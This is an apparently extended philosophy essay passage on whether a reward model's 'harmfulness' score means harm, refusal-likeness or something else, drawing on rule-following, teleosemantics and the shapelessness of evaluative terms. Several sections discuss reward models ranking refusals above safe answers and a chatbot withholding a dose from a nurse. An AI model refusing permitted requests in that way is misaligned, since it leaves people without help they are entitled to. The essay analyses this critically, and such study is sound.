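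Fodor's solution was that errors depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. A horse on a dark night can make someone think "cow" only because cows cause that thought, whereas cows would cause it even if horses never did. It is unclear how this applies to the harmlessness model. Harmful examples made the model sensitive to alarming words during training, but in the finished network, harmful responses may trigger the verdict only because they contain such words. If so, Fodor's test gives the model the determinate content "contains alarming words".

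### What training selected for

Teleosemantics, now the most popular naturalistic theory of mental content, holds that a state represents whatever it was selected to respond to, so content depends on history as well as causes. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, explains the theory with the field's standard example, a frog. When a small dark thing crosses the frog's field of vision, a certain brain state occurs and the tongue shoots out. A BB gun pellet can set off the same state. But frogs still have this mechanism because catching flies, unlike catching pellets, helped frogs survive. So the state represents flies, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

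*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the idea to language models, with training replacing evolution. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, so the function of a set of weights is its role in reducing the loss. The analogy suits reward models particularly well because their loss measures a single kind of success.

The frog's state helped its ancestors by occurring when a small dark thing was moving, when a fly was there, and when food was there, so all three belong in the explanation. Karen Neander favours contents near the "small dark thing" end, which the frog can detect. Ruth Millikan favours contents near the "food" end, because the frog's tongue-snapping only helps it if there is food. Bergman explains that the choice is a trade-off, since "small dark thing" makes the state true more often, but "food" makes a true state more useful to the frog.

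A reward model's verdict has a similar series of candidate meanings. The model responds to alarming words, which helps it pick out harmful responses, which helps it predict the judge's choice. If content is what the model can detect, the verdict may mean "contains alarming words". If content is what had to be true for the model to succeed in training, the verdict means "the judge would call this the more harmful one", because only the judge's choice enters the loss. Neither approach gives a reason to choose the middle candidate, harm.

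If two properties coincided throughout training, as reaching the coin and reaching the wall did in CoinRun, the loss was the same whichever one the network used, so training could not select for one over the other. Cappelen and Dever mention an objection of this kind from Fodor in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). One can reply that training selected whichever property the network came to use, which researchers might discover by inspecting the network. But then the network's mechanism is what makes the content determinate, and the appeal to selection adds nothing.

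Relying on history to fix content also has odd consequences. In a well-known thought experiment, a being called Swampman comes into existence by chance, physically identical to an ordinary person but with no evolutionary past. On the standard version of teleosemantics, Swampman's thoughts aren't about anything. By the same reasoning, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained harmlessness model, the copy would give the same scores as the original, but they would mean nothing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes Nicholas Shea's reply that Swampman would acquire content by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. A reward model with frozen weights doesn't learn, so this reply would apply to the accidental copy only if someone trained it further.

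*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more basic worry. Teleosemantics explains what content a state has within a system that already uses representations, but it was not designed to show that a system uses any. Applying it to a reward model therefore assumes that the network's internal states represent something, which a sceptic about machine content would deny.

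### Interpretation and naturalness

Donald Davidson and other interpretationists hold that a system's states have whatever content makes the best overall sense of its behaviour. Under their principle of charity, an interpretation that makes most of the system's verdicts true is better, other things equal, than one that makes many of them false. The principle favours interpreting the harmlessness model as detecting refusals, because it is then hardly ever wrong, whereas if it is interpreted as judging harm, it is wrong whenever a safe question sounds dangerous.

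An interpreter would have more evidence about what a person's judgments mean than about what a reward model's scores mean. A crowdworker who objected to killing a Linux process would withdraw the objection once someone explained the phrase, which would show that she had been concerned about harm all along. An ordinary reward model returns only a number. Reward models that write a critique first provide more evidence, although the critique may not reflect what produced the score.

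Davidson accepted that several interpretations may do equally well, and compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. The comparison doesn't fit "harmful" and "is not a refusal", because the choice between them determines whether the model made a mistake when it scored the refusal to the nurse above the answer that gave the dose.

David Lewis added a constraint that comes from the world rather than the interpreter. He argued that some properties mark real similarities between things, while others are gerrymandered. When several properties fit the use of a word, the word refers to the most natural of them. Papic notes that philosophers have used this idea against both grue and quus, and it works equally well against quarm. If networks also tend towards natural properties, it may explain why nobody expects a network to learn the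 yellow-pixel rule.

Naturalness is less useful for ruling out the possibility that a reward model tracks refusal rather than harmlessness. Refusals closely resemble each other in being short, apologising and recommending a professional. Harms include poisoning, libel, lost savings and a missing dose, and philosophers dispute whether these have anything in common besides being harms. If the model's content is the most natural property that fits the labels, that property may well be "declines the request". Natural properties may also be ones that people don't recognise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses "non-robust" features, which image classifiers detect but humans find incomprehensible. These features make the classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool them. If some non-robust features are real patterns in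 the world, a reward model could have determinate content that no human language has a word for.

### Borrowing content from the judges

Externalists hold that content depends partly on things outside the speaker. People can use the name "Kripke" for a man they have never met because they learned it through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who knew him. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that language models inherit reference from their training text in the same way, even if they have no mental states. On this view, a language model's sentence "Kripke was a philosopher" is about Kripke, while the same string from a random letter generator isn't about anyone. Koch makes this case for proper names and for what he calls paradigm terms, roughly those that people introduce by pointing to examples.

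A harmlessness model outputs a number rather than a word learned from text, much like SmartCredit, a trained system that Cappelen and Dever discuss. They ask what makes its output of "550" a credit score. Their account starts from Kripke's account of reference and removes the parts that are specific to humans. A similar account of the harmlessness model would trace the score's meaning to the people who trained it. Crowdworkers answered a question containing the word "harmful", and developers trained the network to reproduce their answers, so the score would mean "harmful" no matter how inaccurate the network is.

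On this view, when Tanwar and Atanasova's models ranked refusals above safe answers, the rankings were mistakes about harm rather than correct measurements of something else. Developers want that verdict, and none of the theories based on the network's own dispositions, causes or mechanism supports it as directly.

The drawback is that this content explains almost nothing about the scores. If two networks learned from the same clicks, and one came to track harm while the other came to track refusals, both networks' scores would mean "harmful". Knowing what a model's scores mean in this sense therefore doesn't help predict how it will score the nurse's question.

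The borrowed content is also no more determinate than the word it comes from. Papic describes the qua problem for causal theories of reference. Someone who points at a nugget and says "gold" is also pointing at a metal and at something yellow, so the pointing alone doesn't settle which the word names. Max Deutsch has proposed that it names whichever property was causally relevant to the naming, but Papic answers that several properties are causally relevant at once. A response with burglary tips is likewise harmful, illegal, alarming and not a refusal. Papic complains that early solutions to the qua problem mostly "pass the referential buck" to the speaker's mind. Externalists about reward models similarly rely on crowdworkers to fix the content, though many of them had probably never considered whether withholding a dose counts as harm. The crowdworkers might in turn rely on the English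 language, in which "harmful" could have a definite extension that no individual speaker knows, but whether it does depends on what moral words refer to.

### A test of rule following

Kripke thought that the sceptic could be answered only by looking beyond the individual. On his reading of Wittgenstein, 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 because members of a community check and correct one another's sums, and they would accept 125. Barman and colleagues argue that this solution works better for people than for language models, because a speaker can be corrected by a community whose practice is ongoing, while a model under test is compared only with a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases".

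One study tested whether ten openly available language models grasp rules or only match familiar cases. One experiment used 214 school problems, such as working out a farmer's income from the eggs left over after breakfast and baking. Each model had to turn the problem into a formula, such as (a − b − c)d, then use that formula to solve a second problem with the same structure but a different story and numbers. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas. Their scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4% when the quantities were much larger, although the formulas hadn't changed. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 2.3%.

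In another experiment, Barman and colleagues wrote out a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked the models to show every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. It carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums.

This last result bears on reward models because it shows that a system can give right answers without following the rule that makes them right. The falling scores matter less, since people also make mistakes with 35-digit numbers and nobody infers that they mean quus. The models tested are well behind the best current systems, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that tools or closer supervision of the steps might extend their range. Even a perfect score wouldn't answer the sceptic, because the test covers only a finite set of cases.

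Arithmetic works as a benchmark because the right answer is known in advance for numbers of any length. To build a benchmark for harm, someone would have to decide the nurse's case first. A developer who keeps collecting labels from nurses and retraining the model comes closer to Kripke's community of correctors than a benchmark does. But each correction changes the network, so the practice applies more clearly to a series of models than to any one of them.

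### Accepting more than one content

Another possibility is to stop looking for a single content. Bergman (2021) argues that indeterminacy destroys meaning only if it is unlimited. If the sceptic is right about "plus", any future use is as good as any other, and the word means nothing. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but it is still useful because nobody can correctly apply it to a man with a full head of hair. The frog's state is more like "bald", since it might be about a small dark thing, a fly or food, but it isn't about pellets or distant helicopters. A frog that understood language could still use a sentence with this mixed meaning to catch food.

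Bergman's positive argument starts from the disagreement between Neander and Millikan, who differ even on which content a good theory should assign to the frog's state. Neither intuition nor the explanatory purposes of content settles who is right. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the state has several contents, each useful for explaining something different.

In a later paper, *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) gives up the analogy with vagueness because the frog's possible contents form a definite list, while it is unclear exactly which ways of making "tall" precise are acceptable. He still argues that a state can have multiple contents. Each content sets its own standard of correctness, so a state can be correct in one respect and incorrect in another. He excludes grue-like contents by relying on an unanalysed distinction between natural and contrived resemblance.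 He regards the need for this distinction as everyone's problem.

This view fits the harmlessness model fairly well. Its verdict could mean "contains alarming words", "is not a refusal", "would do harm" or "the judge would call this harmful". These interpretations would give the same result for most consumer chat, so developers can use the score there without choosing among them.

These contents conflict on the ward, which weakens Bergman's reasons for optimism. He defends multiple contents on the ground that they complement each other, as "fly" and "small dark thing" do when specks are usually insects. For the nurse, "is not a refusal" counts against giving the dose, while "would do harm" may count against withholding it. A chatbot trained on the score will be pushed towards one response or the other, and the developers can't tell from a list of contents which push was the mistake. Bergman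 discusses a related case from Manolo Martínez, in which a frog sees a speck that moves too fast for any frog to catch. The frog's past successes can be extended to that speck in more than one way, so the content of its state is indeterminate there. The reward model's content may be indeterminate in the same way for the nurse's question.

Even when one of these theories assigns a single content, that content often isn't evaluative. It may describe the text ("contains alarming words") or predict a judge's choice ("the judge would call this harmful"). Externalism can supply evaluative content because it gives the classifier the meaning of the judges' word "harmful", including the word's function of rating things. Interpretationism and naturalness can do so only if harm is the best or most natural fit to the scores.

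A reward model's score can steer behaviour as praise does even when the property behind it is the length of a text or the presence of an apology. Developers use the score to make some responses more common and others rarer, which is how approval and disapproval work among people, but this use doesn't make the score evaluative. The points for touching the coin in CoinRun had the same effect on the player, and nobody thinks that the game's code represents coins as good.

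## Arguments about whether evaluative words mark a uniform pattern

Many philosophers think that the things that fall under an evaluative word such as "harmful" or "cruel" have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms, a view called the shapelessness thesis. A libel, a poisoning and a missed dose of medicine, for example, seem to have nothing in common besides being harmful. If the thesis is true, any non-evaluative feature that a reward model uses to pick out harmful responses will be present without harm, or absent despite it, in some possible case.

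### Meanings and extensions

The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen states the thesis precisely in *Shapelessness in Context*. The extensions of evaluative terms aren't unified under "independently intelligible non-evaluative relations of real similarity", whether or not anyone takes such relations to be part of the terms' meanings. A similarity is independently intelligible if someone could understand it without understanding the evaluative term. The word "real" excludes contrived groupings such as quarmfulness.

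A weaker claim is only that the meaning of "harmful" includes no neutral similarity, so a competent speaker needn't know of one. This can be true even if the stronger claim is false. Suppose crude hedonists are right that all and only pleasant things are good in themselves. People could still use "good" competently for centuries without discovering this, so pleasantness would be a neutral similarity that unifies the word's extension without being part of its meaning. Simon Blackburn similarly argues that bad people who moralise badly need not be confused about what words mean.

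The weaker claim poses little problem for reward models, because they learn from examples rather than definitions. If all harms shared some hidden neutral feature, a network might learn it from enough examples, even if no crowdworker could say what it was. Only the stronger claim denies that such a feature exists. Because that claim is about what is possible in principle, a pattern too complicated for people to put into words would still count against it, and a network with billions of parameters might capture such a pattern.

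### What McDowell's argument establishes

The usual starting point is a passage that John McDowell published in 1981. Most philosophers accept that the evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative, which means that two things can't differ in value without differing in some other way. For example, if two responses had exactly the same wording, readers and consequences, one couldn't be harmful and the other harmless. McDowell's point is that supervenience doesn't imply that all harmful responses share some non-evaluative feature. However many of them one lists, there may be no non-evaluative description that fits all harmful responses and nothing else.

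A contrived case shows that he is right about the logic. Suppose a table lists every possible situation and marks each one "harmful" or "harmless" by a coin toss. Supervenience holds, because identical situations share an entry, but the situations marked "harmful" have nothing in common apart from the mark.

The argument doesn't show that harm is shapeless. Väyrynen notes that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against the idea, and finds no direct argument in the literature for the stronger thesis that the evaluative is shapeless. The strongest conclusion he has seen explicitly defended is Simon Kirchin's, that the evaluative is shapeless for all we know. Väyrynen replies that the thesis may equally be false for all we know. Shapelessness also doesn't follow from the view that moral properties are not natural properties, because someone who holds that view could still think that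 all and only good things increase some neutrally defined quantity.

Defenders of the thesis mostly rely on examples. Margaret Little lists kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party as ways of being cruel, and asks what they have in common that the pain of a spinal tap lacks. Kirchin describes a child who wants chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but it can be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing the chocolate might be kinder after all if someone has just hurt her feelings. He thinks such variations could go on indefinitely, and that the concept of kindness therefore "outruns" any neutral description of kind acts.

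The examples show that the obvious neutral descriptions fail, but they are weaker evidence that every neutral description would fail. A hedonist could say that in each version of the chocolate case, the kind act is the one a person chooses in order to give the child the most pleasure over her life. That proposal is probably wrong about kindness, but more variations would refute it only if some of them were counterexamples.

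### The reply from learning

In 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that evaluative words must mark a pattern. People learn these words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree on how to apply them to new cases. If the acts that people call cruel had nothing in common, the examples would contain nothing to learn, and the later agreement would be a remarkable coincidence.

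They also emphasise how much moral judgement depends on descriptive information. For example, someone hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She learns that it saved a life and changes her mind, then learns that many more people died as a result and changes it back. Each time, she is responding to a plain fact about what happened, so it is natural to look for the pattern among such facts.

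One answer is that the pattern is real but evaluative, since what cruel acts share is that they are cruel. A child learns the word by drawing on her existing dislike of pain and humiliation and noticing when her parents wince, rather than from bare descriptions. On McDowell's account, these shared reactions and concerns let her apply the word to new cases, and an outsider who lacked them would not know how to. Defenders of Jackson, Pettit and Smith can respond that wincing is a psychological fact, so "makes people like us wince" is itself a neutral description. McDowell's defenders can reply that only warranted wincing counts, since people also wince at harmless spiders. But "warranted" is an evaluative word, so the two sides still disagree about whether the pattern can be described neutrally.

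Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of the view that morality doesn't depend on general principles, gives a different account of learning. According to *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Dancy holds that people can become competent in a whole domain by knowing particular cases. On his account, a principle that emerges from those cases is a "reminder" of the importance a property *can* have. For example, a nurse who has seen a vague instruction lead to an overdose remembers to look out for vagueness, without concluding that vagueness is always bad. This account describes moral experience well, but it doesn't explain how she recognises the new cases in which vagueness matters.

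Some of Dancy's allies appeal to neural networks, which learn to sort examples without anyone giving them a rule. This gives them limited support, because a trained network computes a definite mathematical function of its input. Its success therefore suggests that there was a pattern in the examples, though perhaps one that nobody could state.

A better answer to this reply is that agreement between speakers is evidence of a pattern only in the cases on which they agree. The extension of "harmful" also includes possible cases that nobody has considered and cases where competent speakers disagree. A word could mark a uniform pattern across familiar cases and none across the rest. This would be a problem for developers, because the comparisons they collect come mainly from familiar cases.

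### Pain, horses and old trees

Väyrynen argues that even if the shapelessness thesis is true, it shows nothing special about value, because many non-evaluative words are shapeless in the same sense. "Painful" describes a state of mind, and it seems impossible to say what all painful experiences have in common without using some word for pain. Philosophers have also notoriously struggled to define "horse" or "red" in other terms. Biologists face a similar problem when they classify anatomical structures. The same structure can develop even after a gene that normally contributes to it stops working, so its instances needn't share a molecular description.

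In each case, someone who lacked the word might be unable to continue the list of examples. This requires only that other words can't replace it, which has nothing to do with evaluation. Väyrynen concludes that the examples about cruelty and kindness support, at most, the claim that some properties don't reduce to others.

McDowell might accept the comparison, since he thinks even continuing a number series depends on inclinations people acquire when others teach them the rule. Väyrynen answers that the dramatic conclusions about ethics would then depend on a sweeping view about all thought and language that most defenders of shapelessness haven't endorsed.

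Image classifiers learn to recognise horses from labelled photographs without anyone defining "horse", so the lack of a definition can't by itself prevent a reward model from learning "harmful". However, horses look alike because they share ancestors and anatomy, which also make the horses in new photographs resemble those the classifier has seen. It isn't clear that anything comparable makes one harmful response, such as a libel, resemble another, such as medical instructions that omit a dose.

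Väyrynen thinks that many evaluative words depend on context in the way that "old" does. A bumblebee and a redwood can both be old, but their ages may be centuries apart, so a list of old things from different contexts needn't share any particular age. Within one context, though, all the old things exceed the same threshold. Similarly, once a context settles how much someone must favour her own happiness over other people's to count as selfish, everyone past that point has something neutral in common. "A good philosopher" is more complicated because originality, clarity and rigour all matter. But a hiring committee can settle which qualities count and how much, and its members can then apply that standard to new candidates.

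If "harmful" works like this, each context may have a neutral pattern although the contexts together have none. A harmlessness model could learn the standard for consumer chat perfectly without learning anything about how the standard changes on a hospital ward. People who understand "old" know that the threshold depends on the kind of thing being described, but a learner who had only seen examples about bumblebees might conclude that anything over a year counts as old. Some contexts may also fail to settle a standard. Väyrynen says that in those contexts the word has no determinate extension that could be shapely or shapeless.

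### Whether "harmful" and "helpful" are thick

Philosophers divide evaluative words into thin and thick. Thin words, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate a thing without describing it much. Thick words, such as "cruel" and "generous", seem to both evaluate and describe. Calling someone generous praises her and conveys that she gives freely. In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom describes a dispute about whether the description can be separated from the evaluation. Non-cognitivists, who hold roughly that moral judgements express attitudes, say that it can, so that someone could master the descriptive part of "cruel" without sharing the evaluation, but McDowell denied this.

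If the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word like "cruel" can be separated, a reward model would need to learn only which acts people describe as cruel. Developers could then supply the disapproval by deciding whether a high score earns a reward or a penalty. If the parts can't be separated, a model that has learned only the description will sometimes misapply the word.

Väyrynen suggests testing whether a thick word is evaluative in meaning by asking whether someone can coherently grant that something is, for example, selfish while doubting that it is therefore bad in any way. The test gives mixed results for "harmful" and "helpful", since both can be used without moral approval or disapproval. A gardener can call a spray harmful to aphids without criticising it, and a detective can call a getaway driver helpful without praising him.

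But harming someone usually means making them worse off, and judging whether someone is worse off requires evaluating what is good for them. "Harmful" therefore seems thick even when nobody is moralising. "Helpful" is more plausibly descriptive, because something can further a person's aims whether or not those aims are worth having.

Developers' instructions can make these words more descriptive or more purely evaluative. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, although a dishonest reference letter might serve a user's aims well. That brings "helpful" closer to the thin "good response". A worker who marks a response as harmful might mean that it would injure somebody, which someone could investigate, or only that an assistant shouldn't say it. The latter is close to a bare verdict and gives a network much less indication of what to look for in a new setting.

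### Reasons that change sides

Dancy is also the main defender of holism about reasons. On this view, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one context may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces the general outlook to Aristotle, who thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part.

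Exact quantities, for example, count in favour of the answer to the nurse, who needs the figure in milligrams, but against the novelist's poisoning scene, which could instruct a real poisoner. The same feature is a reason for one response and a reason against the other. In the promise case, by contrast, the broken promise may count against the act throughout but be outweighed by the lives at stake.

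This variation is compatible with a uniform pattern. Suppose that all that mattered was for fewer people to be poisoned. This simple, neutral standard would make exact quantities a good feature on the ward, where they prevent overdoses, and a bad feature in the novel. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are prepared to accept that reasons vary in this way, but insist on an overall pattern. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz defend the opposite combination, in which reasons don't vary but no finite set of exceptionless principles captures morality.

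A neural network can also compute holistic evaluations, because it can let the effect of one feature depend on the rest. A checklist that gives each feature a fixed number of points can't make exact quantities good in one context and bad in another. But the training data may not teach a network when a feature's effect should change. In consumer chat, many of the harmful responses that contain exact quantities may be recipes for something dangerous. A network could learn from them that quantities count against a response, without any examples showing that they count in favor of a response to a nurse.

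### The cruel joke

Sharadin (2024) argues in *Morality first?* that if one kind of value affects how another counts, it may be a mistake to teach a machine one kind at a time. He is arguing against a strategy he calls Morality First, in which developers try to build systems that respond to moral values before dealing with humour, prudence and other kinds of value. He counts RLHF as a partial example because helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty are "arguably moral virtues".

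The strategy makes sense if values interact mainly by outweighing one another. Developers could then teach a system each value separately and work out the weights afterwards. Sharadin objects that values interact in other ways. A moral fact can strengthen or weaken humour. A joke can become funnier when one learns that its target is a terrible person, and less funny when the target is someone everybody loves. One value can also silence another, so that something that would normally count doesn't count at all. Someone might think, for example, that a joke's wit is no excuse at all when its purpose is to bully a child.

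Anthropic came close to treating the values separately when it collected labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in different tasks. Suppose that developers train a reward model on each set of labels and add the scores, giving harmlessness a weight w:

$$r(x,y) = H(x,y) + w\,M(x,y)$$

Suppose a comedian asks an assistant for a joke mocking a politician, and a pupil asks for one mocking a classmate. Suppose also that in both cases the joke scores 4 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness (H) and 2 points lower on harmlessness (M). If the total score is H + wM, the joke scores 4 − 2w points more than a refusal in both cases. The assistant therefore writes both jokes if w is below 2 and refuses both if w is above 2, so no value of w makes it write the comedian's joke and refuse the pupil's.

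Both models take the whole prompt as input, so they can score the two jokes differently, and the harmlessness model should do so if the classmate would suffer more. Separate training therefore fails only if the jokes really have the same rating on each value but different overall verdicts. Silencing would have this effect. The two jokes might be equally witty and equally hurtful, but the wit might count in favour of only one. Training a single network on both sets of labels, as Anthropic also did, wouldn't by itself solve the problem, because each rater's choice still concerns only one value.

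The nurse's case gives the argument a more direct application. How harmful it is to refuse her depends on how helpful the answer would have been. A judge who ignores helpfulness can't assess the harm of withholding it, so the two values can't be fully separated even before anyone combines the scores. (Later sections cover measurements of how the two conflict inside reward models.)

Sharadin presents the idea that values form an interconnected whole as a live and well-regarded view, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. He argues that if it is true, strategies that begin with one kind of value can succeed only up to a point and may distort what the system learns. His alternative is to teach all the values at once, which he admits would be much harder. As a compromise, he suggests that developers teach together the values that interact most. Helpfulness and harmlessness would be obvious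 candidates, and judges could consider both and give a single verdict as the label.

Even if a system could measure exactly how funny, hurtful and politically useful a joke was, those measurements would not determine whether to tell it. Sharadin thinks that developers must either make such trade-offs openly on users' behalf or let users make them.

### Values as inputs

The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes a more radical change. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang described two mistakes in the design of AI. The first is to assume that a system can achieve an evaluative aim across a wide range of circumstances by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy. For example, a hiring program might look for the best candidate by comparing applicants' CVs with those of current staff, and then mark down good applicants who don't resemble them. Chang thinks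 such failures are inevitable because of the nature of value. She wants systems to mostly avoid proxies and process evaluative facts directly, with separate, smaller systems for different kinds of evaluative problem.

The proposal for smaller systems fits well with Väyrynen's account of context. If "a good hire" has a neutral pattern within one kind of job but not across all jobs, a proxy might work for a factory or a philosophy department, but not for both. That would be a reason to use a reward model only in the setting its labels came from.

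It is less clear how to give a reward model evaluative facts. Its labels already express evaluative judgements, since somebody decided which response was more harmful, but its input is text. Developers could add a statement such as "this reply withholds care that the patient needs", but someone would have to make that judgement first. People would have to do so for every response the model scores, and a network that did it by reading the text would have the original problem. Rubrics have the same limitation, since a judge model still has to apply their evaluative words.

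Still, Chang is right that developers often use a stand-in for value without saying what it stands for. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with values, found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

The second mistake, according to Chang, is to assume that one option must be better than another, worse, or equally good. *Human in the Loop!* defines a fourth relation, in which two options are "on a par" if they can be compared but none of the other three relations holds. Typically each is better in some respects, and they are very different but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Her examples include choosing between careers in medicine and architecture. The novelist might face a smaller choice of this kind between a restrained and a lurid version of the poisoning scene.

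A familiar way to distinguish parity from equality is to improve one option slightly. If the two scenes were equally good, correcting a clumsy sentence in the restrained one would make it the better scene. If they are on a par, the correction needn't settle anything. No single score can represent this, because numbers obey the rule

$$r(a)=r(b)\ \text{ and }\ r(a^+)>r(a)\ \Rightarrow\ r(a^+)>r(b)$$

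where a and b are the scenes and a⁺ is the corrected version of a. Giving a and b different scores doesn't help, since that ranks one above the other from the start.

A developer could reply that the score only predicts what judges will choose. If judges split evenly between the original scenes and 52.5% prefer the restrained one after the correction, a gap of 0.1 points describes their choices accurately. But training a chatbot on the score would turn this slight tendency into a marked preference, although neither scene is better. With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, an ideal optimiser would multiply the relative odds of the corrected scene by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7.

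Chang wants machines to recognise such cases and pass them to people. People can then *commit* to an option, which she thinks gives them new reasons to prefer it. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang, the roboticist Nick Hawes, the logician Kit Fine and others are developing tools to do this with toy models. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in Cherwell, she says the change would be expensive but is necessary for alignment.

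Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents which optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options, and treats resolving such choices as a separate problem. Chang's account of parity is controversial, since other philosophers attribute the same cases to vagueness, ignorance or incomparability.

### A network that sees only text

A reward model can fit its training data whether or not harm is shapeless. The 42,000 harmlessness comparisons are a finite list, and a large enough network can match any finite list of consistent labels. The model might also do well on new comparisons from the same source, because the familiar cases may share a pattern that can be described in neutral terms even if harmful things as a whole do not. High accuracy on consumer chat is therefore no evidence against shapelessness.

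Reward models that score only text face a further limitation, because harm depends on the whole situation, including who reads a response and what they do with it. A nurse and someone planning an overdose could type the same question and receive the same answer. The reward model would give the answer the same score in both cases, even if it did harm in only one. This would be true even if harm had a very simple neutral pattern.

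Shapelessness would matter when developers use the model in a new setting, such as a hospital ward. If harm were the same neutral feature everywhere, that would be one reason to expect a network that had learned to detect it in chat to detect it on the ward. If harm is shapeless, there is no such feature. The network may have learned a neutral similarity among the harmful responses in its training data, but that similarity will fail to match harm in some possible cases, and the developers have no general assurance that such cases won't arise on the ward.

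There might be other reasons for confidence in how a reward model classifies new cases. McDowell's outsider has to learn from neutral descriptions, without the evaluative vocabulary. A reward model gets that vocabulary from its underlying language model, which learned from text in which people call things cruel, dangerous or negligent and argue about whether they are. It might classify a new case as harmful because the case resembles ones that people have described in those words. If so, it relies on a pattern in human verdicts, and harmful cases don't need to share a pattern that can be described in neutral terms. This should work best where people have written a lot and mostly agree. Medical writing contains many warnings about wrong doses, but probably much less about what a chatbot owes to someone who merely says she is a nurse.

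A model can have evaluative vocabulary without using it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tested this by showing models choices in which a value and a superficial feature always went together. For instance, a user might consistently prefer options that avoided harm and were written in formal language. The test then separated the two and had the model predict which option the user would choose. On average, nine language models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

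The examples were compatible with both predictions, so a model that followed the style was still consistent with them. It may have identified the value correctly and inferred that the user cared about style. But the result doesn't support developers' hope that networks will favour the evaluative pattern when a neutral one fits equally well. It also comes from language models inferring one user's preferences, not from reward models trained on thousands of comparisons.

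## What realist and irrealist views of value imply

Suppose two crowdworkers know everything that happened to the nurse's patient after the assistant refused to give the dose, and they still disagree about whether the refusal was wrong. Moral realists think that at least one of them is mistaken about a fact. *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?* (Schroeter and Schroeter, 2021) gives the usual minimum for realism, which is that moral statements can be true or false, some of them are true, and the properties they describe don't depend on anyone's mind. Irrealists reject at least one of these claims. Further assumptions are needed to infer from realism that a reward model's content is determinate, or from irrealism that it is indeterminate.

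### Harm and wrongness

The two crowdworkers disagree about the word "wrong", but Anthropic asked its crowdworkers which response was more *harmful*. Some philosophers define harm as a setback to someone's interests. If those interests are whatever a person needs to live and function, then whether a missing dose harmed the patient is a medical question, and someone who thinks that nothing is morally wrong can still answer yes. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) similarly distinguishes the moral domain from the prudential one, which concerns a person's own well-being. The same act can be prudentially right and morally wrong.

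Whether irrealism about wrongness extends to harm depends on the argument for it. Some irrealists argue that moral facts would have to give everyone a reason to act, whatever they want, and that nothing could do this. The claim that a refusal left a patient in pain can be true without giving everyone such a reason, so the argument doesn't affect it. As McPherson and Plunkett note in *After Metaethics* (2025), other irrealists deny that there are any normative facts. These irrealists would accept that the patient was in pain but deny that there is a fact about how much a night of pain matters compared with the risk of an overdose.

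Preference data also suits the word "harmful" better than the word "wrong". On the standard account that Knoks and Slavkovik present, goodness and badness come in degrees, but rightness and wrongness don't. Harm comes in degrees too, so a judge can pick the more harmful of two responses even when both are acceptable or both are outrageous. A record of these picks gives information about relative harm but doesn't show where wrongness begins.

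Still, if some crowdworkers meant only that an assistant shouldn't say such a thing, their labels are moral verdicts. What a model could learn from those labels then depends partly on what moral verdicts are, which is a question in metaethics.

### Views on which there are moral facts

Naturalist realists hold that moral properties are natural properties, the kind that the sciences study. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, quote the philosopher David Brink's suggestion that actions and policies are good in so far as they help people to satisfy their needs, wants and capacities, and bad in so far as they interfere. A judge's label "harmful" could then pick out a functional property, which things have because of what they do rather than what they are made of, so a libel and a missing dose could share it. The label would be correct on an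 unseen case if the response interfered with those needs, and a model trained on enough labels might have learned the property itself, or at least its signs in text.

People referred to water for centuries before anyone knew it was H₂O. Richard Boyd proposed that moral words refer in much the same way, through causal links between a property and what people say. On his account, "good" refers to a property if mechanisms tend, over time, to make people's beliefs about what is good approximately true of that property.

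Non-naturalist realists agree that there are moral facts but deny that moral properties are identical to natural ones. They still accept that whether an act is wrong depends on its ordinary features, so every unseen case has a correct label, as it does for naturalists. But they need a different account of what a model could learn, because a network computes a number from text and nothing non-natural can enter the calculation. At best, the network learns the ordinary features that make responses wrong, and it may not learn even those if they follow no common pattern.

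It is also unclear why judges' clicks should carry information about a non-natural property. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) considers an AI whose designers wrongly assumed that there are no moral facts. It suggests that the AI might still act in line with those facts, because they would have influenced the human values it learned. Naturalists can accept this, since natural properties have effects. Many versions of non-naturalism hold that moral properties have no effects, so their defenders need another explanation of why people's values would match the moral facts.

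### Views on which there are none, or they depend on people

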